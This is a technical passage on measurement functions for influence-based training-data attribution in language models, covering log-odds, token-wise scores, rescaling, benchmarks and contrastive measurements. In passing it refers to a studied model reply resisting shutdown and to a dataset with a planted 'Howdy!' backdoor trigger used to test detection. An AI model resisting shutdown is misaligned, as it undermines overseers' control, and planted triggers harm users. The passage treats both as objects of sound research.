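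Park and colleagues rely on the two papers just described for evidence that log-odds are close to linear. Their own ablations vary the projection dimension, the number of models and the type of kernel, among other things, but not the output function. Their main results do not settle the question either. On CIFAR-10, TRAK reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.271 with 20 models, while influence functions computed on the loss reached 0.037 with one model and only the last layer's gradients. Replacing the loss with the log-odds in that baseline's query gradient would have rescaled each query's scores and left the 0.037 unchanged, apart from any rounding problems.

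Saturation can also occur inside the model, where no choice of φ removes it. Park and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether a sentence answers a question. They removed the squashing function (tanh) just before the final layer, which kept the outputs from saturating and raised the linear datamodeling score.

### Different choices for different tasks

Wang and colleagues used three measurement functions in one paper: negative log-odds for image classifiers, absolute error for regression, and training loss for GPT-2. They noted that the theory permits any measurement function but that some work better in practice. They followed earlier work and did not compare the alternatives.

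The loss is a reasonable choice for GPT-2. Each test passage had 512 tokens, so the log-odds of a whole passage would be indistinguishable from its log-probability, and a sum over that many tokens rarely saturates.

Like the log-odds, the absolute error |g − t| keeps a full-size gradient as the prediction g approaches the target t, whereas the gradient of the squared error shrinks. But absolute error has a corner at zero. If three retrained models predict 9, 10 and 11 for a target of 10, their absolute errors are 1, 0 and 1, although the prediction rose steadily. A linear predictor could fit these predictions perfectly but explain none of the variation in their absolute errors. When models retrained on different subsets predict values on both sides of the target, it is safer to measure the prediction itself and work out afterwards whether each change helped.

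### A rule of choice

For a classifier or a one-token answer, the log-odds is a good default. It gives the same ranking as the loss for a single query, remains informative when the model is very confident, and is likely to predict large effects better. The loss is preferable when the analyst wants to change the average loss, and the margin is preferable when the question is why the model scores one answer above its closest competitor.

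| Measurement function | When to use it | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or log-probability | The goal is to change average loss, or the output is a long text | Scores are zero or tiny for confident answers; a few badly predicted queries supply most of a total |
| Log-odds | The model is confident, every query should count, or the analyst will remove many examples at once | Values are infinite; the top examples only move probabilities from 0.999 to 0.9999 |
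| Margin | The question concerns the closest competitor, or the analyst is fitting datamodels | The strongest rival changes between checkpoints or retrained models; the margin rises while the answer's probability falls |
| Predicted value, for regression | The question is what raised or lowered an estimate | Effects on over- and underestimates add up in a total that was meant to measure error |

The problem with log-odds is easy to miss because the scores look normal. Moving a probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as moving it from 0.5 to 0.91, but only the second change would be noticeable in the model's answers. Listing each query's probability next to its contribution to the total reveals this problem, as well as the opposite problem with the loss.

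## Measuring a whole generated sequence and splitting the score by token

Most outputs that people want to trace are longer than one token. In the shutdown case, Grosse and colleagues measured the log-probability of a three-sentence reply. For a completion y after a prompt x, this measurement function is a sum over the completion's tokens:

φ = log p(y | x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_<t stands for the completion's tokens before position t. The model takes the prompt as input, but the sum includes only the completion's tokens. If it also included the prompt's tokens, documents that made the prompt more likely would score highly too.

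Influence scores are linear in φ, so the score of a training document z splits in the same way:

I_φ(z) = Σ_t I_t(z), where I_t(z) = −∇log p(y_t | x, y_<t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each I_t is the score from measuring token t alone. The split adds no approximation beyond the one already in the influence formula, but it needs one query gradient per token instead of one for the whole completion.

### One surprising token can decide the ranking

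The gradient of a token's log-probability is 1 − p times the gradient of its log-odds, so tokens that the model predicted confidently contribute little to the sum. Suppose that a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris, obviously", and gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.1. The factors are then 0.01, 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose also that each of three training documents raises the log-odds of just one token:

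| Training document | Change in that token's log-odds | Influence on the completion's log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| An encyclopedia entry that supports "Paris" | 10 | 0.10 |
| A list that supports the comma | 3 | 0.30 |
| A forum post that supports "obviously" | 1 | 0.90 |

The forum post ranks first and the encyclopedia entry last, although the entry has by far the largest effect on log-odds. This ranking is correct for explaining why the model wrote exactly this text, because "obviously" accounts for 95% of the completion's negative log-probability. Finding out where the model learned about Paris requires a different measurement.

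Sampled text often contains such tokens, since a model sampling from its own probabilities picks a token with p = 0.1 one time in ten. In a long reply, many mildly uncertain tokens can also outweigh a single surprising one. Fifty tokens with p = 0.9 have factors that add up to 5, so a document that raises the log-odds of all fifty by 0.5 scores 2.5, well above the forum post's score. Documents that share the reply's general style can rank highest this way without supporting anything the reply asserts. Printing the I_t values next to the tokens shows whether a score comes mostly from one surprising token or from many mildly uncertain ones.

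### Measuring a chosen span

If only part of the completion matters, the analyst can give each token a weight m_t, equal to 1 inside the chosen span and 0 outside it:

φ_span = Σ_t m_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

An analyst who has computed the separate I_t values can score any span by adding the values for its tokens. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues) argues that users often want attribution for particular keywords in a response, such as numbers, years or names. Its method traces keywords to text in the model's context window rather than to its training data, but the same need arises in both cases.

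Masking a token removes it from the measurement but leaves it in the model's input. Suppose a model, asked where the Eiffel Tower stands, answers "Paris, the capital of France". The log-probability of "France" depends on the preceding words "Paris, the capital of", so measuring only "France" would tend to find documents about Paris and miss those about the tower. The measured span should include the token where the answer could still have gone another way. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", that token is probably "George", because few continuations other than "Washington" are likely after it.

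Spans should also leave out formatting. In experiments on the fact-tracing dataset FTRACE-TREX, Yu and colleagues found that every training target had a marker before the answer and an end-of-text token after it. They dropped both from the loss for queries and training documents, and scored only the answer tokens.

Scoring each token separately multiplies the number of searches through the training data. Lin, Long and colleagues (2024) speed up each search in *Token-wise Influential Training Data Retrieval for Large Language Models*. Their system, RapidIn, compresses every training gradient by a factor of more than 200,000 and stores the result. It then compresses the gradient of a generated text the same way and searches the stored gradients within minutes, which they report as a speedup of over 6,326 times. According to Yazdanfar's summary, which shares the paper's title, RapidIn compresses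 a gradient by shuffling its entries, flipping their signs at random and adding them up in groups. The influence estimate is the inner product of two compressed gradients, so RapidIn is a form of gradient similarity.

In *RapidIn*, the code that Huawei Lin published with the paper, the token-wise option is off by default and each compressed gradient has 65,536 entries. Its example mixes 52,000 ordinary instructions with 5,000 that contain a planted "Howdy!" trigger, and the task is to find the planted ones. According to Yazdanfar, keyword matching did badly on this kind of test, but embedding similarity did reasonably well because the planted examples resembled the query. The test therefore measures how well a method finds a large group of similar examples more than how well it distinguishes the sources of individual tokens.

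RapidIn also rescales each layer's gradient to unit length before compression. If an analyst rescales each token's gradient separately, the token scores no longer add up to the score of the whole completion.

### Comparing completions of different lengths

Dividing φ by the completion's length, or otherwise rescaling the query gradient, does not change the ranking of documents for a single completion. Rescaling matters when an analyst compares or adds scores across completions.

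*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) divides each score by the completion's information content, −log p(y | x), to put short factual answers and longer worked solutions on a common scale. The information content is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. "Paris, obviously" contains 2.42 nats, while a reply of fifty tokens, each with probability 0.9, contains 5.27.

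Suppose one training document raises the log-probability of both completions by 0.5. For the last row of the table, suppose also that each token's log-odds gradient has length 1 and that these gradients are at right angles to one another.

| Rescaling | Score for the 3-token completion | Score for the 50-token completion | Which completions it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (sum over tokens) | 0.50 | 0.50 | Long ones, which have more tokens to influence |
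| Mean per token | 0.17 | 0.01 | Short ones, if a few tokens carry most of the influence |
| Per nat | 0.21 | 0.09 | Ones to which the model gave a high probability |
| Unit-length query gradient | 0.55 | 0.71 | Ones with small gradients |

The mean and the unit-length gradient lead to different conclusions about which completion the document influenced more. A claim that training documents matter more for one kind of output than for another can therefore depend on the choice of rescaling, and it should hold under at least two rescalings before anyone relies on it.

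Dividing by information content has a simple interpretation. Since

∇log p / (−log p) = ∇[−log(−log p)]

the per-nat score estimates the proportional reduction in the completion's loss. A score of 0.1 for an extra unit of weight means that the loss falls by about a tenth. For a one-token answer, the rescaled gradient equals the log-odds gradient multiplied by (1 − p)/(−log p). This multiplier is 0.995 at p = 0.99, 0.72 at p = 0.5 and 0.39 at p = 0.1. Per-nat scores are thus nearly the same as log-odds scores for confident answers, and they carry the same risk of giving full weight to changes too small to notice. For surprising answers they are smaller.

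### Splitting the score over the training document

The training gradient also splits into parts. Consider a layer that receives an input vector a_s at position s of the document and produces an output vector h_s. The gradient for the layer's weights is a sum of one matrix per position:

∇L(z) = Σ_s g_s, where g_s = (∂L/∂h_s) a_sᵀ

Substituting this into the influence formula gives one score per position:

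I_φ(z) = −Σ_s ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ g_s

Combining this with the split over the completion gives a table with one row for each completion token and one column for each position in the document. The entries add up to the document's score.

Grosse and colleagues warn that a position's score does not measure the effect of deleting the token there. The input a_s contains information from earlier tokens, and ∂L/∂h_s depends on the model's predictions at later positions. If the model gathers a sentence's meaning at its full stop, for example, the full stop may receive a high score even though deleting another word would have a larger effect.

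Position scores are also easy to misread. The model predicts each token from the position before it, so if predicting "George" makes a document about "President George Washington" influential, the heatmap highlights "President". Grosse and colleagues found the heatmaps useful for locating the influential part of a passage but learned little from whether individual tokens had positive or negative scores.

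They also tried to directly define the effect of erasing a token. A token in a training document is both a target that the model learns to predict and an input for predicting later tokens. To erase it as a target, they set its term in the training loss to zero. This gives another exact split of the document's score, by predicted token instead of by position, and someone could make the same change in a real training run. To erase the token as an input, they replaced its embedding, the vector that represents it, with zeros, but they did not find this definition satisfying. Deleting a word from the document would remove it as both a target and an input, and would also shift every later word.

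### Adding up the parts of a training document

Training documents, unlike queries, compete with one another in a single ranking, so here any rescaling can change the order. Suppose that every token in a document has a gradient of length 1. A relevant token's gradient points in the same direction as the query gradient, and the irrelevant ones are at right angles to it and to one another. Ignoring curvature, the scores are:

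| Training document | Sum | Mean | Unit-length gradient | Mean of the three highest token scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, 1 relevant | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100 tokens, 1 relevant | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 100 tokens, 5 relevant | 5 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

The mean and the unit-length gradient both rank the four-token document first, although the last document contains five times as much relevant material. If training gives every token equal weight, a document's contribution to the training loss is the sum over its tokens, so the sum matches the influence formula. Ruis and colleagues avoided the problem by using documents of 512 tokens each, so the sum and the mean give the same ranking.

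The sum has its own weakness. The gradients of irrelevant tokens are rarely at exact right angles to the query's gradient, so their small random contributions accumulate in long documents. A few tokens with very large gradients can also dominate the sum. Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, found that influence functions can overestimate the influence of such tokens. TrackStar, Chang and colleagues' method, rescales every document's gradient to unit length after a curvature correction. This stops documents with large gradients from dominating, but it also discards any real difference in how much the model learned from them.

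### The Controlled Attribution Benchmark

Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to find out when such scores fail. Every query has a one-token answer, as in their retraining experiments, so the results are about how to score training documents and do not compare ways of measuring a long completion.

The benchmark trains Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on documents containing invented facts that it can't learn anywhere else. In the Function Bindings task, a new token such as f2 names a function that returns the new token v2 for every input. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents in seven genres, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The query "The output of f2(67) is" uses a phrase that none of these documents contain. In the Rule Routings task, each rule sends a category of objects to a queue named Cedar or Birch based on one property,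 such as whether a piece of luggage has a red strap. Queries use new nouns and new combinations of properties.

Yu and colleagues varied redundancy by giving each fact between 1 and 50 documents. In one version of Function Bindings, they also added a distractor for every document, a single line that copies the query's format but describes a different function. They measured recall, which is the share of a fact's N supporting documents that appear among the N highest-ranked.

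Existing gradient methods did badly. Without distractors, recall fell from 0.88 to 0.07 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50. With distractors, average recall was 0.00 for TRAK and 0.06 for EK-FAC. BM25, the keyword baseline, scored 0.96 or higher on average in every task. The effect of redundancy is less clear than these figures suggest, because Yu and colleagues trained for about 1,000 steps regardless of the number of documents, so the model saw each document 200 times with one document per fact and four times with fifty.

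Combining log-odds gradients with the mean of each document's ten highest token scores raised recall for six methods, by between 35 percentage points (TrackStar) and 72 (a plain gradient dot product). In one Rule Routings document, item names received the highest scores under cross-entropy, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Under log-odds, queue names received the highest scores, and the document rose to 12th.

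The full results separate the effect of the gradient from that of the pooling (the way of combining token scores):

| Task and method | Cross-entropy, mean | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, mean | Log-odds, sum | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function Bindings, dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Function Bindings, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With distractors, dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
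| With distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Rule Routings, dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Rule Routings, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to dilution, in which a few relevant tokens get lost in the average over a whole document. The results with distractors suggest a simpler problem as well, which is that taking the mean strongly favours distractors because they have only about 12 tokens, while a fact document has about 250. With log-odds gradients, switching from the mean to the sum raises EK-FAC's recall from 0.18 to 0.99, so the top-ten rule can add almost nothing. The top-ten rule's own effect is clearer with cross-entropy gradients, where it raises EK-FAC's recall from 0.59 to 0.89 even without distractors.

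TRAK also gives distractors too much weight because its scores include the factor 1 − p, where p is now the average probability of a document's tokens. The model had nearly memorised the fact documents but predicted the distractors less well, so this factor gave the distractors roughly twenty times as much weight as the fact documents.

Some of the supposed errors may also reflect real influence. The distractor paired with a document about f2 ends in v2, the correct answer to the query about f2, and presents it in the query's format. Training on it could well raise the probability of v2 in the query, even though it never mentions f2. Under recall, any distractor near the top counts as a mistake, but only a retraining test could show whether it is one.

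### Retraining on FTRACE-TREX

In FTRACE-TREX, the dataset for the retraining test described in the previous section, labels mark which of 1.56 million training examples state each fact. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, and chose 50 facts that it had learned from this data. For these facts, 11,522 examples carry the label. They then removed the same number of examples, chosen by each method in turn, and retrained the model. The labelled examples themselves mattered surprisingly little:

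| Examples removed | Share of labelled examples among them | Drop in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled examples | 100% | 9 |
| Chosen by BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| Chosen by TRAK, original version | 13% | 8 |
| Chosen by TRAK, log-odds gradients | 24% | 40 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC, original version | 17% | 30 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC, log-odds gradients and top ten tokens | 28% | 46 |

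Finding the documents that state a fact is evidently a different task from finding those that the model's answer depends on. A method can do well at only one of these tasks, so BM25's high recall on the invented facts does not mean that it identifies influential documents well. Its recall also depends on the queries sharing words with their sources. *DATE-LM* (2025) corrupted labels consistently to break this overlap, and attribution methods then beat BM25.

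The larger drops came partly from damage to related knowledge. Removing the examples that log-odds gradients selected also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind, by 8 to 15 points depending on the method, while accuracy on other kinds of facts changed little. Some of these examples probably taught the model what sort of answer a question calls for. An analyst who wants only the sources of one fact would have to subtract the effect shared by facts of the same kind.

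### Limits for longer outputs

The gains from log-odds gradients may be smaller on ordinary pretraining data. Fine-tuning made the benchmark's models predict the fact documents almost perfectly, which is when cross-entropy gradients vanish. It also damaged the models in other ways, such as lowering accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 49.5% to between 19.7% and 33.9% in the three models tested. Users also have to choose the number of top tokens. Rule Routings worked best with a larger number than Function Bindings did, and someone without a list of known sources has no direct way to tune it.

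Yu and colleagues did not test completions longer than one token. Applying the top-ten rule to a long completion would mean scoring each document by the ten completion tokens it influences most. The documents would then no longer be ranked by a single measurement function, because one document's score might concern the name in a reply and another's the punctuation. Choosing the span of tokens to measure before computing any scores avoids this.

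## Measuring what a text says instead of its exact wording

The log-probability of a completion depends on every word in it. If a model writes "Paris is the capital of France", a training document can raise the sentence's log-probability by stating the fact, by using the same phrasing about another country, or by containing many short declarative sentences. Someone who asks where the model learned this fact wants only the documents that state or imply it.

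Rewording a sentence can greatly change its log-probability without changing what it claims. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compares the original answer options of multiple-choice tests with their most probable paraphrases. For a 1-billion-parameter model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, paraphrasing raised the log-likelihood of correct options by 1.50 on average and that of wrong options by 1.79.

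The form of an answer affects gradients too. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true/false, lettered options and JSON. After a correction for noise, the cosine similarity between gradients was about 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same class of format, but about 0.0 for the same questions in different classes. The answers were often a single letter or word, which leaves little content for the gradient to reflect, but many fine-tuning datasets have answers like these. LESS, a gradient-based method for selecting training data, picked examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool when selecting for the multiple-choice test MMLU.

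### The probability of a content

Let C be the set of all completions that express a given content. The model writes only one completion at a time, so the probability that it expresses the content is a plain sum:

P(C | x) = Σ_{y∈C} p(y | x)

The natural measurement function is φ = log P(C | x). Since ∇p = p ∇log p, its gradient is

∇φ = Σ_{y∈C} ∇p(y | x) / P(C | x) = Σ_{y∈C} w_y ∇log p(y | x), where w_y = p(y | x) / P(C | x)

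The weight w_y is the probability that the model uses wording y, given that it expresses the content at all. Influence scores are linear in ∇φ, so a training document's score on the content is the same weighted average of its scores on the separate wordings:

I_C(z) = Σ_{y∈C} w_y I_y(z)

The earlier repair for a dataset with two acceptable labels was a small case of this formula.

Suppose that the prompt is "Tell me one fact about France" and that the model can say that Paris is the capital in three ways, with probabilities of 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005. The content then has a probability of 0.05, and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Three training documents might have these influence scores:

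| Training document | "Paris is the capital of France" (weight 0.6) | "The capital of France is Paris" (weight 0.3) | "France's capital city is Paris" (weight 0.1) | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A travel blog that begins most sentences with "Paris is" | +0.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| An encyclopedia entry on Paris | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| A list of one-sentence facts about other countries | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

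The blog ranks first for the most common of the three wordings, but it only moves probability to that wording from the other two, so its score on the content is zero. The encyclopedia entry makes the model more likely to state the fact in any of the three wordings.

The weights matter because an analyst who weighted the three log-probabilities equally would give the blog a score of −0.33 and conclude that it makes the model less likely to state the fact. An equal-weight average also counts a paraphrase that the model would almost never write as much as the model's usual wording.

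### Estimating the gradient from samples

Nobody can list every way of expressing a claim, but the model's own samples can stand in for the list:

1. Sample many completions of the prompt from the model's unmodified probabilities.
2. Group them by meaning. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, can put two completions in the same group if each follows from the other. A language model acting as a judge can do the same job.
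3. Average the log-probability gradients of the completions in the chosen group, counting a repeated completion every time it occurs.
4. Use this average as ∇φ in the influence formula.

Among completions that express the content, the model produces wording y with probability w_y. The plain average in step 3 therefore already includes the weights, and multiplying by them would count them twice. The judge doesn't need to be differentiable, because the grouping is a fixed rule about strings. The method is a special case of the score-function gradient, which also works for graded judgements. Averaging comes before the search through the training data, so a hundred samples need only one search.

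The sampling settings also affect the weights. Many systems sample at a low "temperature", which favours completions that are already likely. A setting that squared the three probabilities and rescaled them would change the weights from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The average would then be close to the gradient for a single wording again.

Sampling is wasteful if the model rarely expresses the content. An analyst can instead have another model write paraphrases, then compute each one's probability under the model being studied and calculate the weights directly. Any common wording missing from the list will distort the result.

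### How the procedure can fail

With a content probability of 0.05, a hundred samples will contain about five that state the fact. Five such samples have a 59% chance of missing the third wording and a 17% chance of missing the second. The problem is worse for long replies, where almost every sample is unique. The average then keeps some influence from the particular words sampled, which shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples.

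A group that is too broad can change what is being measured. Suppose the judge also accepts "Paris is a city in France", which the model writes with probability 0.15. The group's total probability rises to 0.20, and three quarters of that comes from a sentence that does not say Paris is the capital. Reading the most common members of each group would catch this error.

Automatic judges make mistakes. Chang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter entailment model to decide whether training passages supported a fact. They checked its decisions by hand and found that 13% of the positive ones and 11% of the negative ones were wrong, mostly when a passage implied the fact without strictly entailing it. Error rates may differ for comparing short answers.

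Averaging also keeps whatever all the paraphrases have in common. In the table, the list of facts about other countries has the highest score on the content because it makes every short factual sentence more likely. Adding translations would hardly help, because a model rarely answers an English prompt in Korean and the Korean sentence would therefore get a weight near zero. Removing the effect of language or format requires varying the prompt too. Another option is to subtract the score of a different claim in the same style. *Concept Influence* avoids output strings by measuring an internal representation of a trait.

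No published work appears to average influence over paraphrases or translations. The procedure follows from the mathematics, but it is untested.

The closest experiment is in *Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), which used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase 988 examples from the fine-tuning data of a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The paper tested whether each paraphrase's gradient was more similar to the original's than to those of other training examples with similar words. Among five candidates, the original's gradient was the most similar 99.3% of the time. When the model wrote its own answer to the paraphrased prompt instead, accuracy fell to 21.8%, compared with 20% for guessing.

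The high figure shows that a gradient can stay similar when a text is reworded, at least if the paraphrase closely follows a long original. The low figure is harder to interpret because a small model's own answer may make different claims from the original. Still, it suggests that paraphrases written by another model and samples from the model itself could be attributed to quite different training documents.

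### What influence methods find in practice

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues built FTRACE-TREX to test whether attribution finds the sentences that state a fact (*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, 2022). They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on Wikipedia sentences with a name masked out, then queried it with template sentences about the same facts. They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the rank of the first correct sentence. On a scale of 0 to 100, BM25 scored 77.6. The best alternative, a combination of TracIn and similarity between the model's internal representations, scored 67.7. BM25's real lead is probably larger, because it searched every sentence while the other methods only ranked a few hundred candidates that always included the correct ones.

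TracIn scored 100 and BM25 87.7 on invented facts, reversing their order on real ones. For this test, Akyürek and colleagues gave each made-up entity four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and reworded the relations between entities. The varied wording probably explains part of the reversal, but invented facts also help gradient methods because the model can't have learned them before fine-tuning. A model may already know a real fact, and then the fine-tuning sentences leave little gradient to detect.

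Chang and colleagues distinguished whether a passage supports a fact from whether it affects the model's answer, which such scores mix together. For each of 5,415 facts, they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. To measure the effect on their 8-billion-parameter model, they trained the finished model for one step on a retrieved sentence and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer.

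| How the sentences were chosen | Mean reciprocal rank of supporting sentences (0 to 1) | Average change in the answer's probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as stating the fact | (correct by definition) | +0.52 |
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41 |
| Gecko, a text-embedding model | 0.620 | +0.31 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90 |

TrackStar was the worst of the three methods at finding supporting sentences, but the sentences it retrieved affected the answer more than sentences that state the fact. A search of all the pretraining data showed the same pattern. BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.687, compared with 0.338 for TrackStar, but BM25's passages raised the answer's probability by only 0.83 points, while TrackStar's raised it by 2.11.

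The one-step test favours gradient methods because they estimate almost exactly what it measures, the effect of a single step from the finished model. Still, Yu and colleagues found a similar result when they retrained models on FTRACE-TREX. Removing the examples that their best influence method chose lowered accuracy more than removing those that BM25 chose.

These results are also a reason not to replace influence with a search by meaning. Gecko was the best method at finding supporting sentences, but the text it retrieved had the least effect on the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces outputs with this kind of search and describes the result as "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

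Some matches to wording come from the query template, which many of TrackStar's top passages largely imitated. Chang and colleagues reduced these matches by estimating the curvature partly from the queries, which shrinks the gradient components that all the queries share. This raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.295 to 0.365 and slightly increased the effect on the answer. The correction changes the curvature matrix but not φ, so an analyst could combine it with a content measurement to reduce the influence of the style that all paraphrases share.

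### Larger models respond to more than shared words

Grosse and colleagues always measured the log-probability of one exact completion, but the most influential passages for their largest model often shared few words with it. In one example, a user asked an assistant for deliberately false information, and it replied that Justin Bieber was Canada's prime minister and had made Nickelback the official government band. The 50 most influential passages for the 810-million-parameter model all contained keywords from the text, such as "Nickelback". Those for the 52-billion-parameter model included political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures.

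For mathematics and code, the influential passages changed with model size in a similar way. For a word problem about selling clips, an influential passage for the smaller model came from a lawsuit about the clips on an elevator cable, while the larger model's top passage solved a trigonometry problem. For a search algorithm with meaningless variable names, the larger model's top passages included the same algorithm in another programming language. Simple factual queries were an exception, because even the smallest model's top passages often contained the relevant fact.

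Translation gives a cleaner test because it changes nearly all the words. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for two queries, one of them the shutdown reply, and translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. In the 810-million-parameter model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translations. Their influence grew steadily across models with 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues found a related trend, with TrackStar's top passages more likely to support the fact in larger models and later in training.

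The log-probability of one string may therefore be a better measure of content in a large model than in a small one. However, this evidence comes from only two translated queries, and large models are still sensitive to form in other ways. Grosse and colleagues found that a passage had much influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. Reversing the order reduced the influence to almost nothing, even though the passage made the same claim.

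Kim and colleagues found that format dominated at every size they tested, from 1 to 13 billion parameters. This does not contradict the results on scale, because Kim's group compared the gradients of short fine-tuning answers without a curvature correction, while Grosse and colleagues measured the influence of pretraining passages on mostly longer completions. Grosse and colleagues also found that the top passages tended to match the query's theme when they counted only the middle layers, while the lowest and highest layers favoured passages that shared words with the query.

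### When shared words are the real cause

A defender of the plain log-probability could reply that a passage with the same words often is the true cause of an output. Language models learn by predicting tokens, so training on a phrase makes that phrase more likely. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that shared words shape a model's internal representations at every depth, even in models trained to recognise similar meanings. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that training data in the right format often improves benchmark scores.

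Retraining experiments show that passages can matter without stating what the model learned. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts that the text supported. The model knew roughly 660 of them. They then removed the sentences that named both entities in a known fact, along with many that named only one, and trained a new model. The new model still knew all but 261 of those facts. The filter relied on matching names, so it probably missed some statements of the remaining facts, but the result is also consistent with models guessing answers from related text.

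The same team looked at grammar, using sentences such as "The boy hurt himself". Many influential training sentences lacked the exact construction but had a related one, as in "the boy hurt his knee". Sindlinger and colleagues describe a separate study in which Dai and colleagues removed influential sentences that matched indirectly in this way, for 15 grammatical phenomena. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random sentences, so at least some of the indirect matches had contributed to the model's accuracy.

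Other matches result from the scoring method. Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the rescaling of each gradient to unit length, which favours very short texts. Many other top sentences named only one of the fact's two entities, but these may well have had a real effect.

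*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) introduces a benchmark for distinguishing documents that support an answer from those that only resemble it. It contains 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, paraphrases that keep the facts, and "anti-documents" that keep the topic and much of the wording but remove or alter the facts. Across nine models and five ways of asking, the best of eleven search methods put a true source in its top ten for 37.3% of answers, and a ranker trained to reject the anti-documents reached 52.2%. These scores measure how often a method finds a supporting source, not whether that source influenced the answer. Li and colleagues also trained the models on the altered versions of the articles, so retrieving an anti-document counts as a mistake even though it could have affected the answer.

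Whether a lexical match is a correct result therefore depends on what the analyst wants to explain. If the goal is to explain why the model wrote one exact sentence, the plain log-probability is the right measurement, and a passage that supplied only the phrasing belongs in the results. To explain why the model made a claim, an analyst can compare a document's scores on several paraphrases of the claim. If the score is large for one wording and near or below zero for the rest, as with the travel blog, the document mainly affected the phrasing.

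A retraining test could show whether the extra sampling is worthwhile. The analyst would retrain the model once without the top documents for a single wording and once without the top documents for the content, then compare how much the probability of the claim drops in paraphrases that neither ranking used. If it drops equally in both runs, the single wording was good enough.

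## Measuring the difference between two outputs

Averaging over paraphrases keeps whatever the paraphrases share, such as the fluent first-person English of a shutdown refusal. To remove that shared part, an analyst can pick a second output that is just as fluent but does not refuse, and measure the contrast between the two:

φ = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

Usually y⁺ is the preferred completion and y⁻ the dispreferred one. Swapping them only reverses the signs. Influence scores are linear in φ, so a document's score on the contrast is the difference of two ordinary scores:

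I_φ(z) = I_y⁺(z) − I_y⁻(z)

Whatever a document does equally for both outputs cancels. Suppose that four documents have these scores on a refusal and on a consenting reply in the same style:

| Training document | Refusal | Consent | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novel told in the first person | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| A story in which a computer pleads to stay on | +0.6 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| A dialogue in which a robot agrees to be switched off | +0.2 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
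| A catalogue of spare parts | −0.3 | −0.7 | +0.4 |

The novel ranks first for the refusal alone but drops out of the ranking under the contrast. The catalogue ranks second under the contrast even though it makes the refusal less likely, because it reduces the likelihood of the consent even more. The two scores are worth printing beside their difference to catch such cases.

For one-token outputs, the softmax total cancels, so the difference in log-probabilities is the difference between the two logits. This is like a margin for which the analyst has chosen the competing token in advance. For longer outputs, the terms for all tokens before the outputs diverge cancel exactly. The terms for identical tokens after that point cancel only in part, because the model predicts them from different preceding text.

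The cancellation also fails if the software rescales each query gradient to unit length before subtracting. Suppose the two gradients are (3, 4) and (3, 0), which share their first component. A document whose training step points along (1, 0) has a contrast score of 3 − 3 = 0. After rescaling, its scores are 0.6 and 1, and the contrast becomes −0.4. Subtracting first and rescaling afterwards preserves the cancellation.

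### Choosing the counterpart

The choice of counterpart determines which effects remain after the subtraction. For the answer "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, subtracting "Lyon" leaves documents that distinguish the capital from other French cities. Subtracting "Berlin" leaves documents that connect the answer to France rather than Germany. If the answer is "Paris, obviously", subtracting "Paris, of course" leaves mostly documents about style.

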